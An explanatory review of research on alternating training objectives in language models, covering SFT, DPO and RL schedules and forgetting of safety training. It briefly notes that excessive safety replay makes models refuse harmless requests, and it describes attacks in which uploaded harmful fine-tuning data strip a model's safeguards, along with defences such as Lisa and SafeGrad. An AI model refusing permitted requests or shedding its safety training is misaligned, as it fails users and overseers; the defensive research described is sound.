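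on the current batches and takes a step on the larger. Each L* is an estimate of the lowest reachable loss, which comes from a separate run on that objective alone. Computing both losses at every step is expensive, so the practical version compares them only every k steps. In between, it keeps updating the figure for the objective in training and reuses the old figure for the other.

With k = 1,000, which is about one pass through the data, Pythia-1B swung widely between the objectives and ended further from the ideal point than with frequent comparisons. The rule explains the swings. When the program is training on DPO, it continues until the DPO figure drops below the stored SFT figure, which doesn't reflect what the model has since forgotten about SFT. After the switch, the program measures the true SFT loss and trains until that drops below the stored DPO figure, which is now also out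 of date. Each phase therefore has to push its loss at least as far down as the last one did, which makes the phases long even though the rule was meant to balance the objectives step by step.

Fernando and colleagues tested all these methods with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The preference data were human judgements of assistant answers, and the SFT data were answers written by GPT-4. When the researchers trained Pythia-1B with DPO and then SFT, the final models were biased towards SFT, even when DPO ran for five epochs and SFT for only one.

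The Llama-3-8B runs used the reverse order, SFT and then DPO, so they don't test the theorem directly. These results are at equal weighting, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4-Turbo preferred the model's answer to the dataset's preferred answer.

| Method | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 65.62% | 72.80% |
| Mixed | 84.22% | 73.40% |
| ALRIGHT | 85.78% | 72.65% |
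| MAXRIGHT | 86.09% | 73.42% |

The paper reports that its methods improve MMLU scores by up to 3%, but the evidence is weak. ALRIGHT scores 74.66%, 72.65% and 75.50% at λ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and this variation looks like noise.

The difference in win rate is much too large to be noise. The sequential runs ended with DPO, so forgetting the preference training can't explain it. These runs more likely lost the full, helpful style of the GPT-4 answers. When asked what goes in a tackle box, one sequentially trained model began, "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks. And maybe a worm." The models trained with the other methods gave complete lists. The sequential runs also had no stopping rule, while the others could stop once they reached a target set by an earlier ALRIGHT run, which may have widened the difference.

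Mixed training did about as well as the two alternating methods, ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT, but needed more computation. Compared with sequential training, it took over 50% more time on Pythia-1B and raised GPU utilisation by more than 35%. On Llama-3-8B, the increases were up to 58% and 7%. The alternating methods needed little more computation than sequential training.

### Interleaving SFT with reinforcement learning

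Reasoning models usually learn by RL on questions with checkable answers, and the most common algorithm is GRPO. The model writes several answers to each question, eight in the experiments below, and each gets a reward R of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer,

A = (R − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

where the mean and standard deviation are over the answers to the same question. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, no answer is better than the mean and the question provides no learning signal. SFT can still use such a question if someone supplies a worked solution.

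Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, first checked that the two methods complement each other. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 120 steps with either RL or SFT, then tested it on 1,000 questions sorted by how often the original model solved them. RL was better on questions the original model usually solved, and SFT was better on those it had failed in all eight attempts. But SFT also made the model fail some questions it had previously solved.

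ReLIFT runs RL and collects the questions on which all eight of the model's answers fail, together with correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. After collecting 64 of these questions, it takes one SFT step on them and returns to RL. SFT steps therefore become less frequent as the model improves. The main run used 8,640 solutions, or about 135 SFT steps among 600 RL steps.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, argue that ReLIFT's SFT steps still overwrite what the model learned from RL. They support this partly by comparing gradients. For a correct answer y, SFT follows the gradient of log π(y|x). The expected RL gradient contains the same term multiplied by the reward and by π(y|x), because the model has to produce the answer before RL can reinforce it. If the model gives the correct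 answer 1% of the time and the reward is 1, the SFT gradient towards that answer is a hundred times as large.

They also found that much of the SFT update can be removed with little loss of accuracy. Randomly discarding half of every gradient during training lowered accuracy by 0.7 points with SFT and 4.2 with RL. Removing half of the total weight change after training lowered it by 0.9 points with SFT and 5.6 with RL. So it should be possible to restrict SFT updates without losing much of what the model learns from them.

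Their method, MIFO, restricts it in two ways. The first is *token selection*. At each position t of a solution, the program computes the entropy of the model's prediction,

H_t = −Σ p·log p

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary and p is the probability of each. High entropy means that the model is uncertain. SFT then uses only the 20% of positions with the highest entropy, which made the weight changes smaller in most layers.

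The second is *parameter freezing*. After each RL phase, the program measures how far each of the model's named parameter blocks has moved and averages this with a record from earlier phases. During the next SFT phase, it freezes the half of the blocks with the highest averages, then unfreezes them when RL resumes. MIFO also collects questions that the model solved once in eight attempts, whereas ReLIFT collects only those that the model failed every time. An SFT phase lasts until the program has used every collected question.

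The table gives average accuracy on six tests for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.0 |
| RL alone | 33.0 |
| SFT, then RL | 33.5 |
| Interleaved | 34.0 |
| Interleaved, token selection | 39.2 |
| Interleaved, parameter freezing | 38.4 |
| MIFO (both) | 40.0 |

Interleaving appears to add 19 points to the base model, but RL alone adds 18. Almost all of MIFO's advantage over the simpler methods comes from its two restrictions on SFT, and either restriction alone provides most of that advantage. The restrictions may contribute less, however. Every score in the "interleaved" row equals ReLIFT's score in the paper's main comparison, so the row is probably ReLIFT, which also differs from MIFO in its choice of questions and its learning rate.

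Overwriting is also an uncertain explanation for the forgetting. Yuan and colleagues report that SFT changed the weights much more than RL in every layer. But their main settings give SFT ten times RL's learning rate, and with an Adam-type optimiser that alone would make the changes larger. They concede that RL might cause the forgetting instead if it made the larger updates. The ablation also has no run that freezes a random half of the parameters, so it can't show whether protecting the parameters that RL changed most is better than simply training fewer parameters.

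### How often to switch

Ma and colleagues compared ReLIFT with three variants on the 7-billion-parameter model. ReLIFT scored 52.6, and RL alone scored 46.9. A variant that ran an SFT step after every eighth RL step, regardless of progress, scored 49.1. Another kept ReLIFT's rule for when to run SFT but used easier questions, and it scored 45.5, slightly below RL alone. Changing the questions therefore lowered the score more than changing the timing did.

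In the third variant, each RL step was followed by an SFT step on the same batch. Accuracy fell to 23.8, below the untrained model's 31.4. Ma and colleagues suspect that the objectives conflicted, but this variant also used SFT on questions of every difficulty, so very fast switching is only one possible cause.

A second experiment gives cleaner evidence about the frequency of SFT steps. It varied how many questions the program had to collect before each step and how hard a question had to be to qualify. The table shows percent accuracy on five mathematics tests after 400 steps.

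| Qualifying questions | 32 collected | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 correct | 41.1 | 49.0 | 47.8 | 45.9 |
| At most 1 correct | 40.5 | 40.4 | 49.3 | 47.1 |
| At most 2 correct | 39.2 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.1 |

Each time the standard loosened, questions accumulated faster and the best number to collect doubled. This fits the idea that there is a best rate of switching, and that too many SFT steps do more harm than too few. The number collected is also the SFT batch size, so noisier gradients could cause some of the harm in the first column.

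The best example of a schedule with fixed phases alternates between two RL objectives. In *Speculate While You Reason*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to do tasks with tools, such as web search, and to predict its own next tool call. If the prediction is right, the software can run the call early and save time. A fixed phrase at the end of the prompt puts the model in prediction mode, so the policy is conditional by design.

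After a short round of SFT on both modes, the schedule repeats a cycle of four steps on the tasks and then eight on prediction, two objectives with very different outputs. Every switch resets the optimiser's state. For Qwen3-4B, the share of exactly correct predictions rose from 44.1% after the SFT round to 61.2%, while task success at least held steady, going from 26.6% to 27.7%.

In a comparison of schedules, the four-and-eight cycle reached 55.2% correct predictions and 26.1% task success, while alternating after every step reached only 31.8% and 10.3%. Training with mixed updates collapsed early. Fast switching approximates mixed training, so it is unsurprising that both failed, but in the quadratic model both do better than long phases. The optimiser may partly explain this discrepancy. If the single-step schedule also reset the optimiser's state at every switch, Adam never had more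 than one gradient to average, and its first step after a reset moves every parameter by the full learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient.

### A fault in the sequential baseline

ReLIFT and MIFO both beat SFT followed by RL in their own papers. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this advantage to software bugs that had weakened the SFT-then-RL runs.

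To save memory, training programs split a large batch into pieces, add up their gradients and update the weights. In DeepSpeed, a widely used library, one memory-saving option passed only the first piece's gradient to the optimiser and silently dropped the rest. A second bug, in other training software, averaged the loss over pieces without allowing for their different lengths. The interleaved methods ran on different software, so the first bug did not affect them. Fixing both bugs raised the average score of SFT alone from 48.3 to 54.0.

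Limozin and colleagues left MIFO out of their comparison because its paper used a different set of benchmarks, but the two papers share six tests, which Ma and colleagues also used. The table gives averages over these six tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, some calculated here from the individual scores. SRFT is a mixed method that adds the SFT and RL losses in every batch.

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
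| SFT alone, corrected | 53.8 |
| SFT then RL, corrected | 58.9 |
| ReLIFT, original result | 52.6 |
| ReLIFT, reproduced by Limozin and colleagues | 50.5 |
| SRFT, original result | 55.9 |
| MIFO, original result | 54.3 |

Corrected sequential training beat MIFO by more than four points, and corrected SFT alone nearly matched MIFO. On Llama-3.1-8B, which was pretrained on much less mathematics, sequential training averaged 43.7 on five tests, compared with 15.6 for ReLIFT and 21.5 for the best competing method. Sequential training also used less computation. A version with only 50 RL steps used about 40% as much as ReLIFT and still beat every interleaved and mixed method on mathematics.

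The likely reason is that GRPO learns nothing from questions the model always fails, the same problem that motivated interleaving. After a full SFT stage, Llama answered about 60% of the training questions correctly at the start of RL, so most of them provided a signal. Interleaving starts RL before the model can answer enough questions to learn well from it, and with ReLIFT Llama's accuracy never passed 30%.

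These results don't rule out interleaving. None of the interleaved runs in this comparison started from a model that had already completed SFT properly, and Limozin and colleagues say doing so might bring further gains. Sequential training also used 46,000 worked solutions, while ReLIFT needed fewer than 9,000, so the ranking could change when solutions are scarce.

Fernando and colleagues' sequential models did worst, but their setup differed from this one in two ways. Their two datasets called for different kinds of answer, while here both stages train on the same mathematics questions and reward the same correct answers. The second stage here also uses RL instead of DPO. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, while RL trains on answers the model has just written, which appears to reduce forgetting.

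### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared SFT and RL on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task and recorded the gain on that task and the average drop on others, including mathematics and two safety tests. SFT used correct answers by a larger Llama model, and RL used GRPO. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points:

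| Target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative drop is a slight improvement. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5-7B, though its losses under SFT were smaller.

Standard theory seems to predict the opposite. Let π* be the distribution of answers that training aims for. Minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising KL(π* ‖ π), which averages over the *target's* answers. The loss rises sharply if the model gives any of them a very low probability, so the model should spread its probability widely and keep its old abilities. RL with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising KL(π ‖ π*), which averages over the *model's own* answers. The model can then concentrate on a few good answers and drop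 the rest with little increase in the loss.

Chen and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show why the prediction fails. The target distribution has two humps, an "old" one for existing knowledge and a "new" one for the task. If the trained model has one hump that starts on the old one, the standard prediction is right. By the time the overlap with the new hump has risen by 0.9, the overlap with the old one has fallen by 0.64 under SFT and 0.70 under RL.

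A real language model can already do many things, so it is more like a distribution with several humps. When the model in the example starts with two humps, RL moves the second to the new task and barely changes the first. SFT loses 0.12 of the overlap with the old hump. All its data come from the new task, so it can fit them better by taking probability away from old knowledge.

This suggests that the crucial difference is the source of the data, but Chen and colleagues also tested other explanations. Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm without GRPO's advantage calculation, learned less than those trained with GRPO but mostly forgot as little. Chen and colleagues conclude that RL causes less forgetting because it trains on the current model's own answers, which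 are called *on-policy* data.

The answers also have to be recent. SFT on correct answers from the *original* model still caused severe forgetting. When the current model wrote new answers at the start of every epoch, SFT reached comparable or better accuracy on the target task with little or no forgetting. In an alternating schedule, a developer could similarly generate new answers at the start of each SFT phase, but only for questions the model can already answer correctly. ReLIFT and MIFO use SFT for the questions it can't answer. SFT is most useful there, but the solutions must come from elsewhere, which makes forgetting most likely.

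Lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its usual value made SFT forget less, but SFT then didn't reach the same accuracy on the target task, even with five times as many epochs.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a related explanation, a theoretical model in which RL strengthens every strategy that solves the training problems, while SFT strengthens only those in the demonstrations. The paper also reports that SFT on solutions by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model, whose answers were presumably closer to Qwen3-32B's. On one science test, the Qwen3 model trained with SFT beat the models trained with RL.

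### The order of stages in released models

If SFT causes most of the forgetting, it makes sense to do it first, when the model has less to forget. Developers report using this order. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes two SFT phases before RL, first a large one on conversation and general reasoning, then a smaller one on tool use and long tasks. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a single SFT stage that mixes chat, reasoning, code and office-type work ("cowork"), followed by RL.

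According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), SFT on its own benefits from several passes through the data, but checkpoints from early in SFT can be better starting points for RL. A developer who stops SFT when the model scores best may therefore have trained it for too long before RL.

To find out how much real pipelines forget, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 models with the checkpoints they came from. An average score can hide forgetting, because a model may lose some facts while it learns others. They therefore counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. Lucky guesses inflate this count, so on questions with k options they subtract

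(1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

where a and b are the accuracies before and after. If a model scores 60% both times on a four-option test, guessing alone accounts for about five points of apparent forgetting.

Most forgetting was low to moderate. Models that went from pretraining to reasoning training improved greatly in mathematics and logic. They lost little elsewhere, apart from moderate losses in general knowledge and large losses on questions about culture. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was an exception, with substantial losses in many subjects. In models that already followed instructions, a small amount of reasoning training changed little, and a large amount had mixed effects with no clear cause. Larger models generally forgot less.

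Harmon and colleagues grouped SFT and RL together because they saw similar forgetting from both, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Chen and colleagues. Chen's experiments are better controlled, since the released models that Harmon studied differ in their data as well as their training method. But Chen and colleagues trained on one narrow task at a time, and real SFT stages often cover many. Training on a broad dataset is partly like mixed training, where each batch also helps preserve some of the other abilities. It may therefore prevent much of the forgetting that SFT causes in narrower experiments.

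## Safety data alternated with user data

When training alternates between safety and another objective, the model may forget the safety training more. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a safety task and a capability task, in both orders, and measured how much accuracy the model lost on the first task while training on the second. Across nine pairs of tasks, the average loss was 17.9 points for safety tasks and 3.8 for capability tasks.

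### Which training a model loses first

The capability tasks were school science questions (ARC) and two sets of common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0). The safety tasks were judging whether a statement about a demographic group is toxic (ToxiGen), answering questions that invite stereotypes (BBQ), and responding well to criticism of an unsafe remark (SaFeRDialogues). Each phase lasted 100 steps, and the experimenters averaged three runs. In the table, the first number is the safety accuracy lost when the capability task came second, and the number in brackets is the capability accuracy lost in the reverse order.

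| | ToxiGen | BBQ | SaFeRDialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 6.9 (0.1) | 43.5 (1.0) | 3.2 (0.4) |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.0 (−0.1) | 46.9 (16.9) | 0.8 (0.0) |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 38.1 (9.3) | 13.5 (7.4) | 4.4 (−1.0) |

Safety lost more in all nine pairs. Ung and colleagues suggest that safety training ends in sharper minima. Suppose training on task A stops near a minimum of its loss, and training on task B then moves the parameters by Δ. The gradient of A's loss is close to zero at the minimum, so the loss rises by about

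½·ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½·λ_max·‖Δ‖²

where H is the Hessian of A's loss and λ_max is its largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalue was markedly larger for ToxiGen and BBQ than for the capability tasks, and across all the tasks it accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting.

Curvature can't fully explain these losses, however. The minimum that ToxiGen training reaches is equally sharp whichever dataset comes next, yet ToxiGen's loss ranged from 4 to 38 points. The answer format also seems to matter. ToxiGen lost the most when paired with CommonsenseQA 2.0, which also has two possible answers. BBQ, ARC and CommonsenseQA all use letters as answers, and BBQ lost three times as much when paired with ARC and CommonsenseQA as with CommonsenseQA 2.0.

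The model may have lost the habit of answering "can't tell" rather than its whole safety training. "Can't tell" is the right answer to many BBQ questions, which don't give enough information for any other. ARC and CommonsenseQA questions always have a definite answer, and after training on them, the model scored 55% and 51% on BBQ. If half the test questions are ambiguous, as in the training set, a model that never answered "can't tell" but got everything else right would score 50%, close to both results.

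The losses were also uneven across demographic groups, which an average safety score can hide. Ung and colleagues define *biased forgetting* as a group's loss of accuracy minus the overall loss. It reached 10.1 points in the worst case. Accuracy fell most on ToxiGen statements about Muslims after each of the three capability tasks.

In a third phase, the experimenters retrained the model on the safety task with only 5% of its examples, or about 110. Safety accuracy returned almost to its original level, with a minor loss on the capability task. This phase still ran for 100 steps, so it saved data rather than computation. In a separate test with all the safety data, a small number of steps also restored most of the accuracy. Both results support an alternating schedule with short safety phases, but the experiment stopped after the third phase.

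### Unsafe examples and ForgetFilter

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, found what looks like the opposite asymmetry. They fine-tuned a safety-trained LLaMA-7B on a mixture of unsafe examples, safe examples and ordinary task data, then trained it on safe examples alone. During the second phase, the model forgot the unsafe examples much faster than the task data. The researchers measured forgetting as the drop in word overlap between the model's output and the text it had learned. The pattern held for biased, toxic and harmful examples, but not in the smallest model they tested, a GPT-2 with 334 million parameters.

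The two results are compatible if training mostly erases whatever it contradicts. Zhao and colleagues also used BBQ, but they made the unsafe examples by replacing the "can't tell" answers with stereotypes. The later safe examples taught the opposite answer to the same kind of question. When the safe examples came from a different area of safety, the model forgot unsafe examples and task data at about the same rate. So whether the model loses safe or unsafe behaviour depends on the content of the next phase, and neither is fragile in itself.

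Zhao and colleagues turned this difference in forgetting into a filter for user data, called ForgetFilter:

1. Save the safety-trained model, then train a copy on all the user data.
2. Train that copy on safe examples for 1,000 steps.
3. Discard every user example whose word overlap has fallen by more than 0.1.
4. Go back to the saved model and train it on what remains.

The table compares this filter with other ways of handling user data that contains biased examples. A bias score of 0 means no preference for stereotypes, and the task score measures question answering.

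| Treatment | Bias score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| User data only | 0.57 | 82.4 |
| User data, then a safety phase | 0.01 | 75.7 |
| Safe examples mixed into user data | 0.41 | 79.3 |
| ForgetFilter | 0.08 | 83.1 |

A final safety phase removes nearly all the bias but lowers task performance by almost seven points. ForgetFilter avoids this drop because no safety phase follows the user data, but it requires training the model three times. It also requires safe examples that cover the kind of unsafe content in the data, which a developer may not know in advance.

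The same paper includes a true alternating schedule, in which 2,000-step user phases on the biased mixture alternated with 2,000-step safety phases on unbiased examples for 24,000 steps, or about six cycles. The bias fell during each safety phase but returned quickly in the next user phase. Its peaks grew higher over the run, so repeating the cycle did not make the model resistant to the bias. Fast relearning is useful when a schedule returns to a wanted skill, but here it restored the bias. Filtering the user data beforehand kept bias much lower in every user phase.

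### Bi-State Optimization

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu et al., 2024) studies alternation as a defence for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. A customer may upload harmful examples, by accident or to remove the model's safeguards, and the company can't easily separate them from the rest. Bi-State Optimization (BSO) takes K₁ steps on the company's own safety data, then K₂ steps on the user's data, and repeats. The aim is to minimise f(w) + h(w), where f is the loss on the safety data and h is the loss on the user data.

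In the main experiments, Llama-2-7B first learned from 10,000 safe answers. The user data were 5,000 examples for SST-2, the task of classifying sentences as positive or negative, and 10% of them were harmful. Training used LoRA and ran for 20,000 steps, or 20 cycles of 1,000. An automatic moderator checked the model's answers to 1,000 unseen malicious requests, and the harmful score is the percentage of answers it flagged as unsafe.

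The score was 33.9 before any user training and 51.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. Alternating between 500 steps on each dataset reduced it to 46.0, undoing about a third of the damage. Alternating between 100 alignment steps and 900 user steps, which takes far less extra computation, gave a score of 48.4. Huang and colleagues cite Fernando and colleagues' theory in support of alternation, but that theory covers ALRIGHT's random switching, not long phases.

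The order of the phases may also have made alternation look worse. Each cycle ends with user data, so training finishes with the phase that damages safety. A short alignment phase at the end might have lowered the score, as the third phase did for Ung and colleagues, but the paper does not test this.

To explain the weak result at 100/900, Huang and colleagues tracked three quantities. With few alignment steps, the alignment loss rose steeply over the run, and the gradient of f + h shrank and then grew again. At 900/100, the gradient approached zero and the *drift*, their name for the swing, was smallest. They conjecture that excess drift causes the harm, because a phase that moves far from the previous checkpoint ends at a model that suits only one of the losses.

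The correlation doesn't establish this cause. In the two-quadratic model, giving one objective most of the steps also produces a small swing, because that objective dominates. Alignment may have dominated at 900/100, which would lower both the alignment loss and the drift.

### The proximal term

Lisa, short for "lazy safety alignment", adds a proximal term to both phases:

alignment phase: minimise f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − v‖²

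user phase: minimise h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − u‖²

Here v is the checkpoint from the end of the last user phase, u is the checkpoint from the end of the last alignment phase, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-quadratic example, the penalty makes even a very long phase stop short of its optimum, with a fraction ρ/(a + ρ) of its starting distance remaining, where a is the curvature. With both curvatures at 1 and optima at 0 and 1, ρ = 1 shrinks the swing from 1 to 0.33, and ρ = 10 shrinks it to 0.05.

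The fraction doesn't depend on the number of steps, provided that each phase is long enough to minimise its penalised loss. A phase of 900 steps then counts for no more than one of 100. The proximal term should therefore weaken the effect of the step allocation, and the SST-2 results agree:

| Steps on alignment, user data | BSO harmful score | Lisa harmful score | Lisa task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
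| 1000, 0 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 3.6% |
| 900, 100 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 94.6% |
| 500, 500 | 46.0 | 37.9 | 94.4% |
| 100, 900 | 48.4 | 40.9 | 95.1% |
| 0, 1000 | 51.6 | 32.0 | 86.0% |

Between 900/100 and 100/900, the harmful score rises by 11.1 points with BSO and by 5.6 with Lisa.

Huang and colleagues prove that Lisa converges if ρ is greater than L, the smoothness constant of the losses. A loss has smoothness constant L if its gradient never changes by more than L times the distance moved. The proof uses the function

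D(u, v) = f(u) + h(v) + (ρ/2)‖u − v‖²

The alignment phase minimises D over u while v stays fixed, and the user phase minimises it over v while u stays fixed. A neural network's loss can curve downwards, but by no more than L. If ρ exceeds L, the penalty outweighs this, and each penalised loss is a bowl with a single minimum. Each phase then lowers D by at least (ρ − L)/2 times the squared distance between its new end point and its previous one. D can't fall forever, so these distances shrink to zero. The ends of the alignment phases settle at some u\*, and the ends of the user phases at some v\*, with

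∇f(u\*) + ∇h(v\*) = 0

The paper describes this as a stationary point of f + h, but the two gradients are evaluated at different points. At the end of an alignment phase, ∇f(u\*) equals ρ(v\* − u\*), so u\* and v\* coincide only where both gradients are zero. Lisa therefore converges to a limit cycle when the objectives conflict. In the quadratic example with ρ = 1, it alternates between 0.33 and 0.67, where the gradients are 0.33 and −0.33.

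Huang and colleagues also call a large ρ necessary, because their bound on the gradient becomes infinite as ρ falls to L. But a bound that becomes infinite says nothing about whether training diverges. The two quadratics have L = 1 and converge to a limit cycle for any positive ρ. The theorem also assumes that every phase finds the exact minimum, which 100 steps of a real optimiser won't do. In the experiments there was no visible threshold, and the harmful score at 100/900 fell gradually:

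| ρ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 49.0 | 47.4 | 41.7 | 40.9 | 37.1 | 36.3 |
| Task accuracy | 95.4% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 95.1% | 94.6% | 94.5% |

### Where Lisa's safety comes from

An ablation separates alternation from the proximal term. These are averages over user data with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% harmful examples:

| Method | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
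|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.3 | 95.3% |
| Alternation alone (BSO) | 46.1 | 95.2% |
| Proximal term alone | 32.5 | 87.0% |
| Both (Lisa) | 39.6 | 94.8% |
| Alignment data mixed in | 43.3 | 95.3% |

Alternation alone improves the harmful score by about two points, and the proximal term alone by about sixteen. Adding alternation to the proximal term makes the model less safe by seven points but recovers nearly eight points of accuracy. So the proximal term accounts for most of the safety improvement, and alternation lets the model learn the user's task. Huang and colleagues explain that the proximal term alone keeps the model near its starting point, where it is safe but hasn't learned the task. With alternation, the saved checkpoint changes at every switch, so the model can move much further from its starting point over many cycles.

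The ablation tests the proximal term alone only at ρ = 1, so a weaker fixed penalty might have reached the same compromise as Lisa without alternation. The details of a penalty matter a lot. As another baseline, Huang and colleagues adapted elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which also penalises distance from the original aligned model. EWC ended with a harmful score of 42.9 and only 18.2% accuracy.

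SST-2 is also a forgiving test, since the table of step allocations shows that 100 user steps per cycle are enough to learn it. GSM8K's arithmetic problems need more learning. Each cell gives the harmful score and then the task accuracy:

| Method | OPT-2.7B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.8, 6.6% | 52.3, 22.1% | 46.9, 24.3% |
| Alignment data mixed in | 49.2, 7.1% | 48.9, 21.5% | 46.1, 22.8% |
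| Alternation alone | 48.0, 7.4% | 48.0, 23.0% | 43.4, 23.4% |
| Lisa | 35.0, 2.4% | 36.8, 17.9% | 36.7, 28.0% |

Lisa was the safest method on every model, but it lowered Llama-2's accuracy by about a fifth and OPT's by nearly two thirds, while Mistral's accuracy rose. These accuracies are noisy, since another table in the paper gives 14.3% for what appears to be the same Llama-2 run. Alternation without the proximal term did not reduce accuracy on Llama-2 or OPT, and reduced it by about a point on Mistral.

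The harmful score is an imperfect measure of safety. A Llama-2 model that had never seen the alignment data scored 24.1 after fine-tuning on clean SST-2 data, better than the aligned model's 34.6. It may have answered many malicious requests with just "positive" or "negative", which a moderator would classify as harmless. The score also doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests.

Lisa combines well with other defences. Huang and colleagues paired it with Vaccine, which perturbs the model's internal representations during the first alignment stage to make it more robust. The average harmful score on SST-2 fell to 32.9 with 94.0% accuracy, which was about as safe as using the proximal term alone and much more accurate. In a separate test on user data with 10% to 100% harmful examples, filtering out examples flagged by a moderation model gave an average harmful score of 39.1,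 compared with 39.9 for Lisa and 34.2 for both together. However, the filter and the harmful score appear to rely on the same moderation model, which would favour filtering.

### Later tests of Lisa

Defences are hard to compare because researchers rarely test them on the same data. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, reviewed 24 recent methods and found that over 60% had been evaluated on a combination of datasets that no other method used. They built a common test with seven tasks and ran Lisa on it. Lisa did worse than plain LoRA fine-tuning when the user data were benign, and better when 30% of the examples were harmful. A company with mostly honest customers would therefore get worse results on most fine-tuning jobs in exchange for protection against the few harmful ones.

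*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Lisa with simple mixing on Gemma-3-4B. Huang is a co-author, so this test is not fully independent. Each defence had the same 100 safety examples. The harmful score, averaged over user data with 5% to 25% harmful examples, was 49.4 with ordinary fine-tuning, 32.8 with Lisa and 22.8 with mixing. Task accuracy was about 94% in all three cases. A different moderator judged the answers, so the scores aren't comparable with those of Huang and colleagues.

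This comparison may be unfair to alternation. The run made ten passes over 1,000 user examples with a batch size of ten, for a total of 1,000 steps. At Lisa's original settings, 1,000 steps is a single cycle, and the model would see the safety data only during the first 100.

Later papers tend to keep the original schedule. *LSSF* (2026) runs Lisa as a baseline with 100 alignment steps, 900 user steps and ρ = 1, and *Safety Anchor* (2026) also takes its settings from the original paper. These tests provide little evidence about faster or slower alternation.

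Huang and colleagues alternated safety and user data for 20 cycles, the most among these studies, followed by Zhao and colleagues with six. Neither run settled at one point. In the 20-cycle run without a proximal term, the drift was still considerable after 20,000 steps, and in the six-cycle run the bias peaks were still growing. Huang and colleagues varied how they divided the steps within a cycle but kept every cycle at 1,000 steps. A cycle of 10 alignment steps and 90 user steps would have the same proportions as one of 100 and 900, but it might behave much more like mixed training.

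### Safety data in every batch

Mixing is the simplest alternative, and Huang and colleagues' results don't clearly favour either method. On SST-2, mixing had a lower harmful score than alternation alone (43.3 against 46.1). On GSM8K, alternation was better on all three models. With Mistral, the two methods were nearly equal over four datasets.

The two methods also used different amounts of safety data. Mixing added 1,000 alignment examples to the 5,000 user examples, so alignment data made up about a sixth of its training set. Alternation used alignment data in only a tenth of its steps, but drew on ten times as many distinct alignment examples.

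Mixing in safety data can fail when the data are scarce. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to stop it from becoming misaligned in general. Mixing in about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers slightly reduced general alignment. Giving those examples more weight helped, but the model then learned the intended task less well. Azarbal and colleagues suggest that the model overfits the few safety examples without keeping the broader behaviour.

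Excessive replay of safety examples can also make a model refuse harmless requests, according to *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026). *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adapted several methods from continual learning, including Dark Experience Replay, which stores old examples together with the model's earlier output scores. This method reduced harmful answers after fine-tuning on one task and kept task performance, but increased unnecessary refusals. In the 2026 paper's experiments, which trained on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, the order of the tasks affected how much safety the model lost. Task order could also affect safety in an alternating schedule with several user datasets.

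### Removing conflicting gradients

Like PCGrad, projection methods for safety remove the part of one gradient that opposes the other. Yi and colleagues first measured whether the gradients conflict. The cosine similarity between the user and safety gradients was 0.02 when the user data were clean, −0.05 when a quarter of them were harmful, and −0.16 when all of them were. So the two objectives were almost independent on average when the data were clean, and the conflict came from the harmful examples.

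Their method, SafeGrad, takes both gradients at every step. If the inner product of the user gradient g_u and the safety gradient g_s is negative, it replaces g_u with

g_u − (g_u·g_s / ‖g_s‖²)·g_s

and then adds the safety gradient. To first order, the user's part of the step can no longer raise the safety loss. SafeGrad's average harmful score was 4.0, far below the scores for mixing and Lisa, with 93.7% task accuracy. Even with 25% harmful data, it stayed at 4.2.

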